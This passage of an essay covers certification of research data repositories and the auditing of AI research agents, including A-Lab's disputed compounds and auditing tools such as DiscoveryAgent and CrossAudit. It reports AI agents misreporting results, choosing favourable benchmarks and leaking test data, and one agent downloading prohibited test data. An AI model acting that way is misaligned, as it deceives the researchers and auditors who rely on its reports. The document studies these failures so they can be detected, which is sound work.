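Only repositories that offer level A care can get the certificate. Kaggle would be near level Z. Level A means something different in older applications. In the 2023–2025 version, it was the lowest level of care, at which the repository distributed content as deposited. Applicants must now also say whether they are generalists or specialists, and specialists must name their field.

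### From self-assessment to certificate

A repository applying for CoreTrustSeal certification first assesses itself against each requirement by writing a statement, supplying evidence and rating its compliance. It pays a fee of €3,000, and two reviewers from repositories that already hold the certificate read the application. They can begin with a quick check that the applicant actively preserves data for a defined community. For each requirement, they then accept the rating or ask for a revision. CoreTrustSeal's *Application and certification process* allows up to five versions of the application and a maximum of two years. The board makes the final decision.

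Training slides by Dolinar (2025), who works at Slovenia's social science data archive, use three invented answers to show how a reviewer might treat requirement R03, continuity of service. The repository must have a plan to keep its data available through a disaster, a loss of funding or its own closure. The first repository says it is unlikely ever to close, and offers no plan. The second says closure is unlikely because it has steady funding and a committed parent organisation, and that it is working on an official agreement with that parent. The third says a national repository would take over its collection, and links to the written agreement.

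The first answer is a claim without evidence. The second describes some real protection, but a repository without a formal written agreement with a successor can't rate itself higher than "in progress". If it claimed to have "implemented" the requirement, the reviewer would ask for a revision and explain why. If it rated itself "in progress", CoreTrustSeal's *Best Practice for Reviewers* (2026) allows the reviewer to ask for a timetable, and the repository could still be certified. When it applied for renewal, the new reviewers could look up that request and would expect a signed agreement or a clear explanation of why there was none. The third answer would probably pass, although the reviewer would have read the agreement without checking that the national repository had the money or storage space to honour it.

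A certificate lasts three years. The repository stays on the public list for another six months while it renews, so some listed repositories have expired certificates.

CoreTrustSeal publishes successful applications in a permanent archive but deletes their attachments, which it asks applicants to summarise in the text. Before the next round of review, reviewers also remove comments that the applicant has dealt with. The published application therefore shows the repository's final claims, but probably not everything it had to fix. Unsuccessful applications stay private.

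### Peers as auditors

This arrangement only partly matches the usual types of audit. The applicant pays for the review, as in a second-party audit, but the money goes to the foundation and the reviewers are volunteers. CoreTrustSeal charges the same fee whether or not the applicant succeeds. It gives a repository a 33% discount on its next certification if its staff complete at least six reviews. Reviews of rejected applications count towards the discount, so reviewers have no financial reason to approve a weak application.

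The secretariat assigns applications to reviewers, which stops applicants from choosing a lenient one, and the fee is fixed and paid into a central fund. CoreTrustSeal therefore has something like two of the four changes from the Gujarat pollution trial. It lacks the back-checks, because nobody repeats the reviewers' work or visits the repository to compare it with the documents. The reviewers also belong to a small community. Their own repositories will need approval from peers within three years, and they elect the board from among themselves. That could encourage leniency, but it also means they know the work well enough to recognise an evasive answer.

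Volunteers keep the scheme very cheap. According to CoreTrustSeal's *Financial Statement 2025* (2026), the foundation awarded 56 certifications that year and spent €34,969 in total, or about €620 per certification. A data archive is much simpler to examine than an AI company, but €620 is too little to pay for an investigation.

### ISO 16363

CoreTrustSeal describes its certificate as the first of three levels. The second is the German nestor Seal, based on the standard DIN 31644, and the third is certification under the international standard ISO 16363, for which outside auditors visit the repository.

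According to Dolinar, the nestor Seal has 34 requirements and five certified repositories, while ISO 16363 has more than 100 requirements and two certified repositories. By November 2025, 263 repositories had received a CoreTrustSeal certificate, and 133 of them had one that was still valid. Dolinar estimates that most CoreTrustSeal applicants need a few weeks of teamwork. An ISO audit takes more preparation because it has over six times as many requirements as CoreTrustSeal, and the repository has to pay for professional auditors' time and travel.

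A site visit gives stronger assurance because auditors can see things the repository did not choose to write down. A CoreTrustSeal reviewer can read a policy of daily backups, but an auditor on site can ask an employee to restore a file from last Tuesday, and can ask junior staff what happens when the only person who understands the system is on holiday. However, the repository also pays for this audit, so it is still a second-party audit.

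For most repositories, the practical choice is between CoreTrustSeal and no certificate. A standard that two organisations have met provides strong assurance, but only about those two. A useful compromise would be to visit a few randomly chosen CoreTrustSeal holders each year. Even ten visits would give other applicants a reason to describe their practices accurately, but would probably cost much of the foundation's current income of about €67,000.

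### TRUST, FAIR and truth

The TRUST principles for repositories, published in 2020, often appear alongside these certificates. The letters stand for transparency about what the repository offers, responsibility for keeping its holdings intact, user focus, sustainability, and secure, reliable technology. The principles cover largely the same topics as CoreTrustSeal, but no one reviews evidence or issues a verdict, so a repository can claim to follow them without being audited.

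Under the FAIR principles for data, published in 2016, a dataset should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In practice, it should have a permanent identifier and a searchable description. People and software should be able to retrieve it by a standard method, though they may need permission. It should use formats and terms that other systems can read, and come with a licence and a record of where it came from and how it was produced.

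A false dataset can meet all of these conditions. Krishna Murthy's fabricated protein structure had a permanent identifier, a named depositor and a free public file in the format that structural biologists use. These features made it easier for other researchers to find and reuse the structure. They also helped critics download and examine it, which is a good reason to want FAIR data, but meeting the FAIR principles doesn't show that a particular dataset is true. The principles require provenance, but a depositor can invent that too.

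CoreTrustSeal doesn't claim to fill this gap. Its quality requirement, R10, covers technical quality, such as file formats and complete descriptions. Dolinar distinguishes this from the scientific quality of the original work, which the repository doesn't have to judge. The repository must still give users enough information to decide whether the data suit their purpose. The provenance requirement covers the period from deposit onwards, so a certified repository should be able to prove that nobody secretly altered a file after it arrived, but not that the depositor took any measurements.

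Certification might still have made the stroke dataset harder to publish on Kaggle. CoreTrustSeal asks repositories how they check depositors' identities and what information they request to confirm that the data were collected legally and ethically. A curator who had to request that information would at least have noticed that "Confidential source" was a poor answer.

### Does certification improve repositories?

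Supporters of certification have plausible reasons to think it improves repositories. Dolinar, who sits on CoreTrustSeal's board, says that applicants document their processes, reflect on them and receive outside criticism. *Certification Frameworks for Scientific Data Repositories* (2026) calls such frameworks "benchmarks for rigorous data stewardship". But there is little direct evidence that certification makes repositories lose fewer files or serve their users better. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified repositories wouldn't settle the question, since well-run organisations are more likely to apply.

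The renewal figures are hard to interpret. About half the repositories that had ever been certified had no valid certificate in November 2025. Some were probably renewing, and others may have closed, merged or decided that the benefits didn't justify the work.

Michael Power's objection that organisations learn to produce paperwork for auditors also applies to repository certification. The World Data System's *Best Practices & Certification Resource Hub* offers applicants policy templates and examples of real applications. These are valuable to a repository with three employees. A borrowed disaster plan is better than none if the staff follow it, but a reviewer who sees only the plan can't tell whether they do.

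Researchers could use the published applications to track repositories through successive renewals and count how many requirements moved from "in progress" to "implemented". This would still rely on the repositories' self-reports. A better test would be to request a random sample of old datasets from repositories before and after certification, and record how many arrived intact and how many a specialist could still open and understand.

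### AI in curation and search

Repositories have begun to use AI for work that their certificates cover. ICPSR, a large social science archive at the University of Michigan, has tried it in depositing, describing and searching for data, harmonising variables from different studies, reviewing privacy and deciding on access. ICPSR (2026) reports on a talk that two of its directors, Aalap Doshi and Jeannette Jackson, gave in May. One tool, TurboCurator, suggests improvements to a dataset's description before a curator reviews it. Another, Bucketizer, sorts deposited files into data, documentation and other material.

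The archive also found that a small model running on its own computers did better than OpenAI's at recognising variables and producing frequency tables. This matters for confidential records, which ICPSR can't send to an outside company. ICPSR didn't need AI to find that 58% of the files in one rescued dataset were duplicates. It compared checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, which match when two files are identical.

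These are useful reports from an experienced archive, but they come from the people who ran the experiments and include no error rates. Some errors also matter much more than others. If Bucketizer mistakes a codebook for data, a curator can easily move it. If a model doing a privacy review misses a detail that identifies a survey participant, the archive can't undo the disclosure once people have downloaded the file.

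Zenodo, a general repository, already uses machine learning to identify keywords and detect spam. According to its *AI Usage Notice v1.0*, planned suggestions for depositors will be optional, and users will have to review and accept each one. ICPSR also wants AI to support human judgement rather than replace it. Ben Green's research is a reason for caution about relying on human judgement, since people often accept a computer's bad advice.

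None of CoreTrustSeal's 16 requirements is about AI, but several apply to it. Repositories must document their workflows and how they change them, which should include any step that a model performs. They must also keep an audit trail of changes to data and descriptions. One of Dolinar's examples of good practice is a repository that saves each version of its data-processing software and records when it applied the software to a dataset. A repository that did the same for its AI tools could later find every label that a faulty version had produced, which the protein databases often couldn't do with copied labels.

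The requirements are weaker on whether the labels are correct. The quality assurance evidence that Dolinar lists includes a repository's checks and how it resolves problems, but not a measured error rate. A reviewer could approve a well-documented workflow in which the model is wrong a fifth of the time and busy curators accept most of its suggestions. To check for this, the repository could have curators label a few hundred random files without seeing the model's answers, then compare the two sets of labels. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because reviewers may not hear about the change until renewal.

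The requirements for search have a similar gap. Repositories must describe their search facilities, but they don't have to show which datasets their ranking software favours. If the software regularly puts older, heavily cited datasets first, a sound new dataset could go unused even if it meets every FAIR principle.

### Governing data made for AI

Certification also starts too late to address some problems. Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, examine Bridge2AI, a US National Institutes of Health programme that funded four large biomedical and behavioural datasets designed for use with AI. They divide the governance of such data into six steps. The first two cover choosing the data, including what to collect and why, and the other four cover using it responsibly.

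The projects had to respond to public concerns before the data existed, and handle consent differently depending on how they obtained each kind of data. They also had to decide where to store the data, how much control participants would have over sharing, and who could download a copy. The projects chose differently on public consultation, storage and access, but Clayton and colleagues found enough common themes to suggest some shared good practices. They compared how the projects made these decisions but did not test which choices protected participants best.

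CoreTrustSeal partly covers consent and access through its requirements on ethics, rights and security. But a repository that receives a finished dataset can only ask whether the participants consented. It can't ask them about a use nobody had foreseen, such as training a commercial model, or remove their records from a model that has already been trained. The people who plan the data collection are much better placed to address both problems.

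## Auditing research done by AI agents

AI agents now do some of the research whose results end up in repositories. They choose analyses, write code, run experiments and draft papers, sometimes for days without a person checking their work. An auditor has to establish whether each conclusion follows from the steps the agent actually took, which may number in the thousands.

### A-Lab and its 41 compounds

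A-Lab is a laboratory in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from databases of compounds that computer calculations predicted to be stable.

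The laboratory also identified its own products. The article now has a slightly different title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and describes the procedure:

1. A powder scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on the compounds in it. For each target, the software trained a neural network on simulated patterns of known compounds with the same elements, plus a pattern calculated from the target's predicted structure.
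2. A hundred variants of the network each named the compounds they detected in a sample, and the software accepted the most common answer.
3. A second program adjusted a model of those compounds until it fitted the measured pattern as well as possible. This method, Rietveld refinement, also estimates how much of each compound the sample contains. If the fit was poor, a person analysed the pattern by hand.
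4. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory counted it as a success. Otherwise it tried another recipe.

### The reanalysis and the correction

Chemists at Princeton University and University College London checked A-Lab's results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 compounds, the original 41 and two more that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. In their view, A-Lab had misidentified most of them, and other researchers had already reported the few it identified correctly.

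The main problem was disorder. Suppose a known compound contains two metals whose atoms are scattered at random over the same positions in the crystal. A database might predict a "new" compound in which the same atoms alternate in a regular arrangement. If the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, X-rays may not distinguish the two compounds. The main database behind the predictions contained no disordered compounds. Leeman and colleagues thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They argued that anyone who claims a new material must also test whether known materials explain the X-ray pattern just as well.

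Gerbrand Ceder, one of the two scientists who supervised the project, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he defended the work but conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples" (XRD is X-ray diffraction). Another chemist told Chemistry World that until AI systems learn to handle disorder, a knowledgeable person will have to work out what a laboratory has made.

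A formal correction took more than two years. In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the remaining 40 successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this reanalysis. The article now claims 36 successes out of 57 targets, although the one-line summary in the PubMed Central copy still mentions 41 novel compounds.

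The correction settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour, but some disagreement remains about whether the products were identified correctly. Szymanski and colleagues say that for each of the 36, the fit is satisfactory only if the target is included, whereas the critics thought that known materials often fitted better. Szymanski and colleagues also count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and the critics do not. A-Lab may therefore have made many of the intended compositions without making a new material.

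### What a record has to contain

Outsiders could challenge A-Lab because the original paper came with its diffraction patterns. When an AI agent does research on a computer, the equivalent evidence is spread across code, logs, intermediate files and drafts. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes a study of two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers. The study found that such systems may choose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misuse performance metrics, or report only the best of many runs. Readers could easily miss these faults in the finished paper, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them.

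A complete log is still hard to use if nothing connects it to the paper. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), who work at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, give the example of an agent that claims a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points when its experiment log shows a smaller gain. The false sentence might be buried among hundreds of recorded calls to a language model. To find the mistake quickly, an outsider would need:

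- the claim as a separate item with its own identifier
- a link from the claim to the exact row and value in the experiment log
- the versions of the code and data that produced the log
- the result of every check on the claim, and who or what carried it out
- discarded results and changes of plan, including instructions from people

Two existing standards cover part of this. W3C PROV, from the web's standards organisation, describes provenance in terms of entities such as files, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or programs responsible. RO-Crate packages research files with a description so that others can reuse them. Together they can show that a particular script turned a particular dataset into a table.

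According to Yin and colleagues, neither standard treats the link between a claim and its evidence as a basic part of the record. That link matters because a sentence can derive from an earlier draft without any support in the data. Laboratories can add such links as extra labels, but two laboratories may choose different labels, and an auditor then can't run the same search on both. Yin and colleagues would keep both standards for the finished package and add a shared format for claims, evidence and checks. Their paper is a proposal, and they acknowledge that a well-documented claim can still be false.

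Current practice falls well short of this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined what 24 working research systems had made public. About 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the starting numbers that make a run repeatable) or the step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking whether a result was new, the point on which A-Lab went wrong. This last figure is less certain, because the people classifying the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

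### Finding planted errors

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a good record helps an auditor. The research system of the same name saves the state of its code, data and reasoning at every step. A separate AI program, the audit agent, can search these records and rerun analyses.

The researchers took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project on classifying stars by how their brightness changes. They altered 25 of the claims to make the results look better and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. They repeated this with five different selections of false claims and scored the auditor by F1, which combines the share of false claims it found with the share of its accusations that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

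The best auditor model scored 0.965 with the full record but only 0.268 with just the final report. Calling all 50 claims false would have scored 0.67, so the model probably labeled very few of them false when it had only the report. This suggests that even a capable auditor can do little with a polished report alone.

The researchers ran the same test on claims from two other systems, and the auditors did less well with those systems' records. One report had raised the data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the dataset summary only pointed to another file with the true value. Another report had dropped a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

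Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper that an AI had written. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the saved records and the audit agent. The second group found an average of 3.5 errors each, compared with 0.25 in the first. The groups were tiny, and because the second group had both the records and the agent, the study can't show which of the two helped. The agent also made mistakes. It withdrew one reported error after a participant used a figure in the paper to show that the error wasn't real.

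The audit agent also found a real fault. During a project on proteins, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the data reserved for its final test, which its instructions prohibited. The audit agent traced the download to a particular round of work. The researchers went back to the last clean version, blocked the source and repeated the later rounds.

The researchers built DiscoveryAgent, designed the test and chose the competitors, so this is first-party evidence. The test measured only whether claims agreed with the record. A badly designed experiment that an agent reported accurately would have contained no planted discrepancy for the auditor to find.

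### How many claims an auditor can trace

A test with real claims gives a better idea of how often records are missing. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own research system, XCIENTIST, with three others on three computing problems. XCIENTIST specifies in advance which comparisons and files each stage of a project must produce.

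The audit asked up to three questions about each claim. Did the cited source support the idea? Did the tested program match the described method? Did the experiment support the conclusion? A system fails on the second question if, for instance, it tests a replacement for an existing model but describes the result as the effect of an addition to that model. The answer could also be that the records were insufficient to decide. Adding up the published counts for all three problems gives these totals:

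| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Not enough records to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 (7%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 (50%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 (59%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 (42%) |

XCIENTIST's claims were much easier to trace, but it is less clear whether they were more accurate. EvoScientist had only one confirmed mismatch, about the same rate as XCIENTIST, though others could have gone undetected because records were missing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that missing records account for most of the gap between the systems. They also defined the three questions and built XCIENTIST to keep the records needed to answer them, which gave it an advantage over systems designed for other purposes. The comparison shows that a research system can keep such records routinely.

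### An auditor from another company

Many research agents use a model from the same family to review their work. In *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026), a model from a different company reviews each step before the next one can begin. Simple scripts first check for problems like missing units and sources, and no model can overrule them. The reviewing model then compares the work with rules written by a person, and can block it only by citing a rule. If the two models still disagree after three rounds, a person decides. A version-control system stores the rules, reports and decisions, and records every change.

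Dong uses a variant of CrossAudit in his chemistry research, with an OpenAI model auditing an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. By 3 August 2026, the auditor had completed 21 audits and raised 23 distinct problems. Later audits confirmed that the agent had fixed 20 of them. Dong did not run a comparison without the auditor, so nobody knows how many of these problems he or the agent would have caught anyway.

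The two researchers also ran a trial with 30 artificial pieces of research, ten clean and 20 containing a total of 43 planted defects. The scripts caught 17 defects, a Claude auditor caught 38, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught 41. But GPT-5.1 blocked all 30 pieces, so its verdict didn't distinguish the clean ones from the defective ones. One rule required "each numeric entry" to have a unit and a source. GPT-5.1 applied it literally to minor technical entries, while Claude applied it as apparently intended.

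The trial has serious flaws, which Dong and Chen report. They had planned to keep the list of defects secret, but it was public from the start. An audit of their project by another company's model revealed this, and they accepted its findings. The two auditors also ran under different conditions. A program rather than an AI wrote the test material, so neither auditor was checking work by its own model family. The trial therefore doesn't show whether using a different company's model helps.

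All three systems let researchers audit their own work. In CrossAudit, the researcher chooses the auditor, writes the rules and could rerun an unfavourable audit before publishing the history. The audit is therefore first-party, even though the auditing model comes from another company. An outsider could use the same records for a third-party audit, much as investigators of incidents at AI companies rely on internal logs.

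### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose two auditors each miss 10 errors out of 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about 1 of the 100. If they have the same blind spots, both will miss the same 10, and the second audit will increase confidence in the work without catching any more errors.

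A-Lab's checks were not independent. Its refinement program tested the compounds that the neural network had proposed, and both relied on the same predicted structure for the target. A good fit could therefore seem to confirm the network's identification even when a disordered compound explained the diffraction pattern equally well.

For language models, the best evidence concerns favouritism towards their own writing. Dong and Chen cite experiments by Panickssery and colleagues in which models recognised their own writing and rated it more highly. When further training changed how well the models recognised their writing, the results suggested that recognition caused the higher ratings. Later studies weaken this finding. One found that much of the apparent favouritism reflected real differences in quality. In another, researchers repeated the tests without revealing who had written what,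 and only about half of the previously significant cases remained significant.

AI models may also miss the same scientific errors, but this is less clear, and Dong and Chen call it a conjecture. It is plausible because companies probably train their models on much of the same public text, so models from two companies may both accept a mistake that is common in the scientific literature. The CrossAudit trial offers slight evidence against this. GPT-5.1 caught five defects that Claude missed, Claude caught two that GPT-5.1 missed, and together they caught all 43. But the instructions named the kinds of defect to look for, and GPT-5.1 reported so many problems that about 32 of its 41 matches could have arisen by chance.

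The danger from shared misconceptions probably depends on the task. They are unlikely to matter when an auditor compares a percentage in a paper with the value in a log, because this requires little scientific judgement, and DiscoveryAgent's auditors did it well. They are much more likely to affect a judgement about whether a method suits the question. For arithmetic, scripts are safer than AI auditors. While preparing a new trial, Dong and Chen found that a four-line script gave the correct answer every time, whereas an AI auditor used the right inputs and conversion factor but made multiplication errors up to 20 times as large as the discrepancy it was investigating.

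In a better experiment, researchers would plant errors of judgement, such as an unsuitable control group, in work by models from several companies, then have each model audit all of the work, including its own. They could count how often the models missed the same errors and check whether each model missed more in work from its own model family. Human specialists should also check a sample, since an error that every model misses would otherwise go unnoticed.

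### Keeping a person responsible

Mo argues that even a reliable AI auditor can't take over responsibility for research. Scientists who give false explanations can lose their reputations or jobs, which gives others some reason to believe what scientists say. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its account of its reasoning may not match what it did. In Bovens's terms, it can answer a forum's questions but can't face consequences. Mo therefore wants papers to state what AI contributed and which person was responsible for verifying each contribution.

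Nobody can check everything an agent does in a week, so Mo proposes three levels of review. Software would check every result for consistency, people would examine random samples and anything the software flagged, and experts would fully review the claims with the highest stakes. The random samples can reveal errors that the software misses.

Naming a responsible person could also become a formality. Ben Green's doubts about human review apply here too, since a scientist who signs off on hundreds of AI-generated results may stop questioning them. CrossAudit is designed to save people's time by sending them only unresolved disputes, but an auditor as strict as GPT-5.1 was in the trial would send them nearly everything. Dong and Chen did not record how much human time their live system required, so it isn't yet clear whether one researcher could responsibly supervise it.

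## Do the arguments carry over to scientific data?

Researchers developed the argument for independent oversight mainly by studying banks, employers and government agencies. An archive of protein structures doesn't make decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan, so it isn't obvious that the argument applies to it.

The argument for auditing assumes that a system's operator knows more about it than outsiders do and has an interest in staying silent about its errors. In a company the two usually go together, but a laboratory can have one without the other. The argument also assumes that the people harmed can't object effectively and that no other check would catch the errors. Both assumptions are usually true for welfare claimants and job applicants, but less often for scientists.

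### The premises one by one

Each premise holds for some scientific data and is weaker for others:

| Premise | A case where it holds | A case where it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The stroke and diabetes datasets, which have no documented origin | X-ray structures, which come with experimental data |
| Unequal knowledge | AI research agents that leave incomplete logs | A-Lab, which published its diffraction patterns |
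| Conflict of interest | Krishna Murthy, who fabricated protein structures | Bert Janssen, who worked on a competing structure and exposed one of them |
| Errors at scale | Protein labels that software copies from record to record | A dataset that nobody reuses |
| People harmed who cannot object | Patients whose doctor relies on a faulty stroke model | Chemists who disputed A-Lab's compounds |
| No existing check | Kaggle, which leaves uploaders to describe their data | The Protein Data Bank, which checks every entry |

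In the social cases, opacity often comes from secrecy, which a law can end by making a company open its files. In science, opacity more often has other causes. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition: a process is "epistemically opaque" to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Large simulations and neural networks are opaque even to their makers, because nobody could check every step. For an old dataset, the problem may be that the record of where the data came from no longer exists. An auditor with legal powers still can't make a neural network easy to follow or recover a lost record.

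The people who collected a dataset usually know more about its faults than the people who reuse it. But a laboratory often has less reason than a bank to hide what it knows, and an archive can require it to share the underlying measurements. A greater danger is that the knowledge will be lost. If the only person who knew about a faulty sensor leaves, even the laboratory may not be able to answer an auditor's questions.

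Researchers want publishable results, which gives them a reason not to look too hard for mistakes. Their rivals have a reason to look for them, and often have the skills and data to find them. An employer's competitors rarely have either. Rivalry is best at exposing mistakes in surprising claims in busy fields, and does little to expose them in a routine table of glucose readings.

The premise about scale is at least as strong in science as elsewhere. Amsterdam's model scored one city's welfare applicants, but a wrong label in a reference database can affect any study that uses the database. *Garbage in, garbage out* (Hanson, Stall and colleagues, 2023), a commentary on AI in the Earth and environmental sciences, adds that researchers feed one model's results into another, which passes on the first model's errors.

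Other scientists who are harmed can object by reanalysing the data and publishing a rebuttal, but patients usually can't. Neither could the children whose photographs an engineer collected to train an autism detector.

### Reasons to rely on science's own checks

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), who helped build the first "robot scientist", gives one reason to think science needs less oversight: "nature is honest". A company may adjust its software to pass an audit, but the physical world doesn't try to deceive the person measuring it. Another laboratory can also often repeat a measurement, as researchers did when they tested the labels on 122 enzyme sequences, whereas in hiring people may not agree on what a correct result is.

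Open data also let outsiders look for mistakes, as two researchers did with a protein structure published in 2015. Peer reviewers examine papers before publication, and other laboratories may try to replicate the results afterwards. Adding audits to these checks would take money and staff. Hanson and colleagues estimate that even preparing a dataset carefully for a good repository usually takes at least several weeks.

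A related objection is that critics may expect too much of AI. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that scientists always risk being wrong when they generalise from evidence, even without AI. Demanding full transparency from an AI system before trusting its results could therefore hold it to a stricter standard than scientists apply to each other.

These are good reasons not to copy the rules for hiring software into every laboratory, but they have limits. Even if nature is honest, Murthy was not, and King himself warns that AI scientists could "automate error". He wants their development to include complete provenance and accountability. Some measurements also can't be repeated. *Data and AI for science* (Norori, Albornoz and McBride, 2025), a report for the International Science Council, notes that observations of natural phenomena can be unique. If an instrument misrecorded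 a volcanic eruption, scientists can examine the instrument and its records, but they can't measure the eruption again.

Science's own checks also depend on somebody being curious. Researchers built many models from the diabetes dataset before Gibson and his colleagues reported its faults. Auditors can check data on a schedule, even when nobody finds it interesting.

### Computational reliabilism

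Durán and Formanek offer a more general reason to trust computations that nobody can follow. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A bad machine may produce one good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup more likely, even if the drinker doesn't understand how the machine works.

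In the same way, scientists can be justified in believing the results of a simulation if it is reliable. Durán and Formanek identify four sources of evidence for this:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
- robustness, which means that models built in different ways give the same result
- the past successes and failures of similar methods
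- the knowledge of experts

They consider tests stronger than expert judgement alone. But in climate science, researchers have to rely more on experts because there are few data to test some simulations against.

As an example of robustness, they describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other divided the population into areas connected by travel. The two closely agreed on when the epidemic would peak, although the second predicted that 5 to 10% more of the population would be affected. The agreement is a reason to trust the timing, but both simulations used the same starting conditions, so comparing them couldn't have revealed a mistake in those conditions. Similarly, AI auditors with the same blind spots can agree with each other and all miss the same mistake.

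Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy is not enough to show reliability. He discusses a neural network that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces. Its AUC was very high (0.954), but its makers included no scientific account of what makes someone a criminal. For Durán, evidence of reliability also includes sound scientific concepts and scrutiny by other people, such as debate and attempts at replication.

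Humphreys argues that a single serious error can make a system unreliable, however rare such errors are. The American software NarxCare, for instance, wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that after such an error, scientists should ask which evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. If the same error recurs when they rerun the program under similar conditions, the fault is probably systematic. If it was a random failure, they may still be justified in trusting the program.

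That reply works only if someone notices the error and can investigate it. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues that errors may be opaque and that a system's internal features matter to its reliability. A good track record is therefore not always a substitute for examining how the system works.

### Who keeps the record?

A record of reliability has to include failures, and a system's maker has an obvious reason to remember its successes better. The methods for judging a system must also be reliable. For example, a simulation that needs random numbers can mislead if the program that generates them is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

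In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) suggest relying on certifiers, because most users can't assess a complicated system themselves. The certifiers would apply recognised standards, and other experts would scrutinise their work. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main components and design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them.

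The certifiers would have to examine the users as well as the software. Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also applies computational reliabilism to people and AI working together. It treats complementarity, where the two do better together than either would alone, as one sign of reliability. Given Ben Green's findings on human review, complementarity needs to be measured.

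Schmidt and Blatt also argue that higher stakes should require greater reliability. Suppose a program labels a million proteins and is right 99% of the time. The 10,000 wrong labels may be tolerable in a broad survey of protein families, but not if doctors use individual labels to choose treatments.

Computational reliabilism is therefore a good argument against requiring scientists to understand every step of a computation, but a poor one against audits, because it makes the record of past performance more important and someone has to check that record. AlphaFold comes close to meeting this need because outsiders can compare its predictions with experimental structures in a public archive. The models built on the stroke dataset don't meet it, and neither do CoreTrustSeal's certificates, which require no measured error rates.

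### Reuse, rewards and consequences

Reuse in a setting far from the original is one of the strongest reasons for more oversight, because a good record in one setting may mean little in another. Durán describes the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused software that worked properly on Ariane 4 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program allowed for it.

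Data can fail in the same way. Tornado reports come mostly from places where many people live. They may accurately record what people saw, but according to Hanson and colleagues, a model trained on them is likely to predict too many tornadoes in cities and too few in the countryside. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, note that models that are accurate in training often fail unexpectedly in real use. The people who collect data can't anticipate every later use, and those who reuse the data may not know what to ask.

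Scientists also get few rewards for preventing such problems. Ghosh (2025), in *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science*, writes that neuroscientists have limited incentives to adopt shared data standards, which can be hard to learn. Adoption stalls without continuing funding for support. Norori and colleagues recommend recognising data stewardship as a scientific career and giving people incentives to learn its skills.

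Badly designed requirements can make matters worse. The American Geophysical Union introduced rules on data deposits for its journals in 2019 and began enforcing them in 2020. Most authors then deposited their data in Zenodo or figshare, two general repositories that quickly issue a permanent identifier. Hanson and colleagues found that many deposits were easy to find and download, but lacked the details of provenance, calibration and uncertainty that others would need to reuse the data reliably. Researchers had complied with the rules without making their data much easier to trust. Michael Power described the same problem in audits of hospitals and universities.

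Scientific data have greater consequences outside the laboratory, where governments may use them to prepare for disasters and doctors may use them to choose treatments. The people affected have as little chance to check the data as a welfare applicant has to check a fraud score. The social argument for oversight applies most fully to these uses, and it would make sense to require an outside audit for them even if none was needed earlier.

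### The AI Act's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction between research and practical use. It exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if they were developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption isn't limited to universities, so a drug company's internal model for finding promising molecules would probably qualify.

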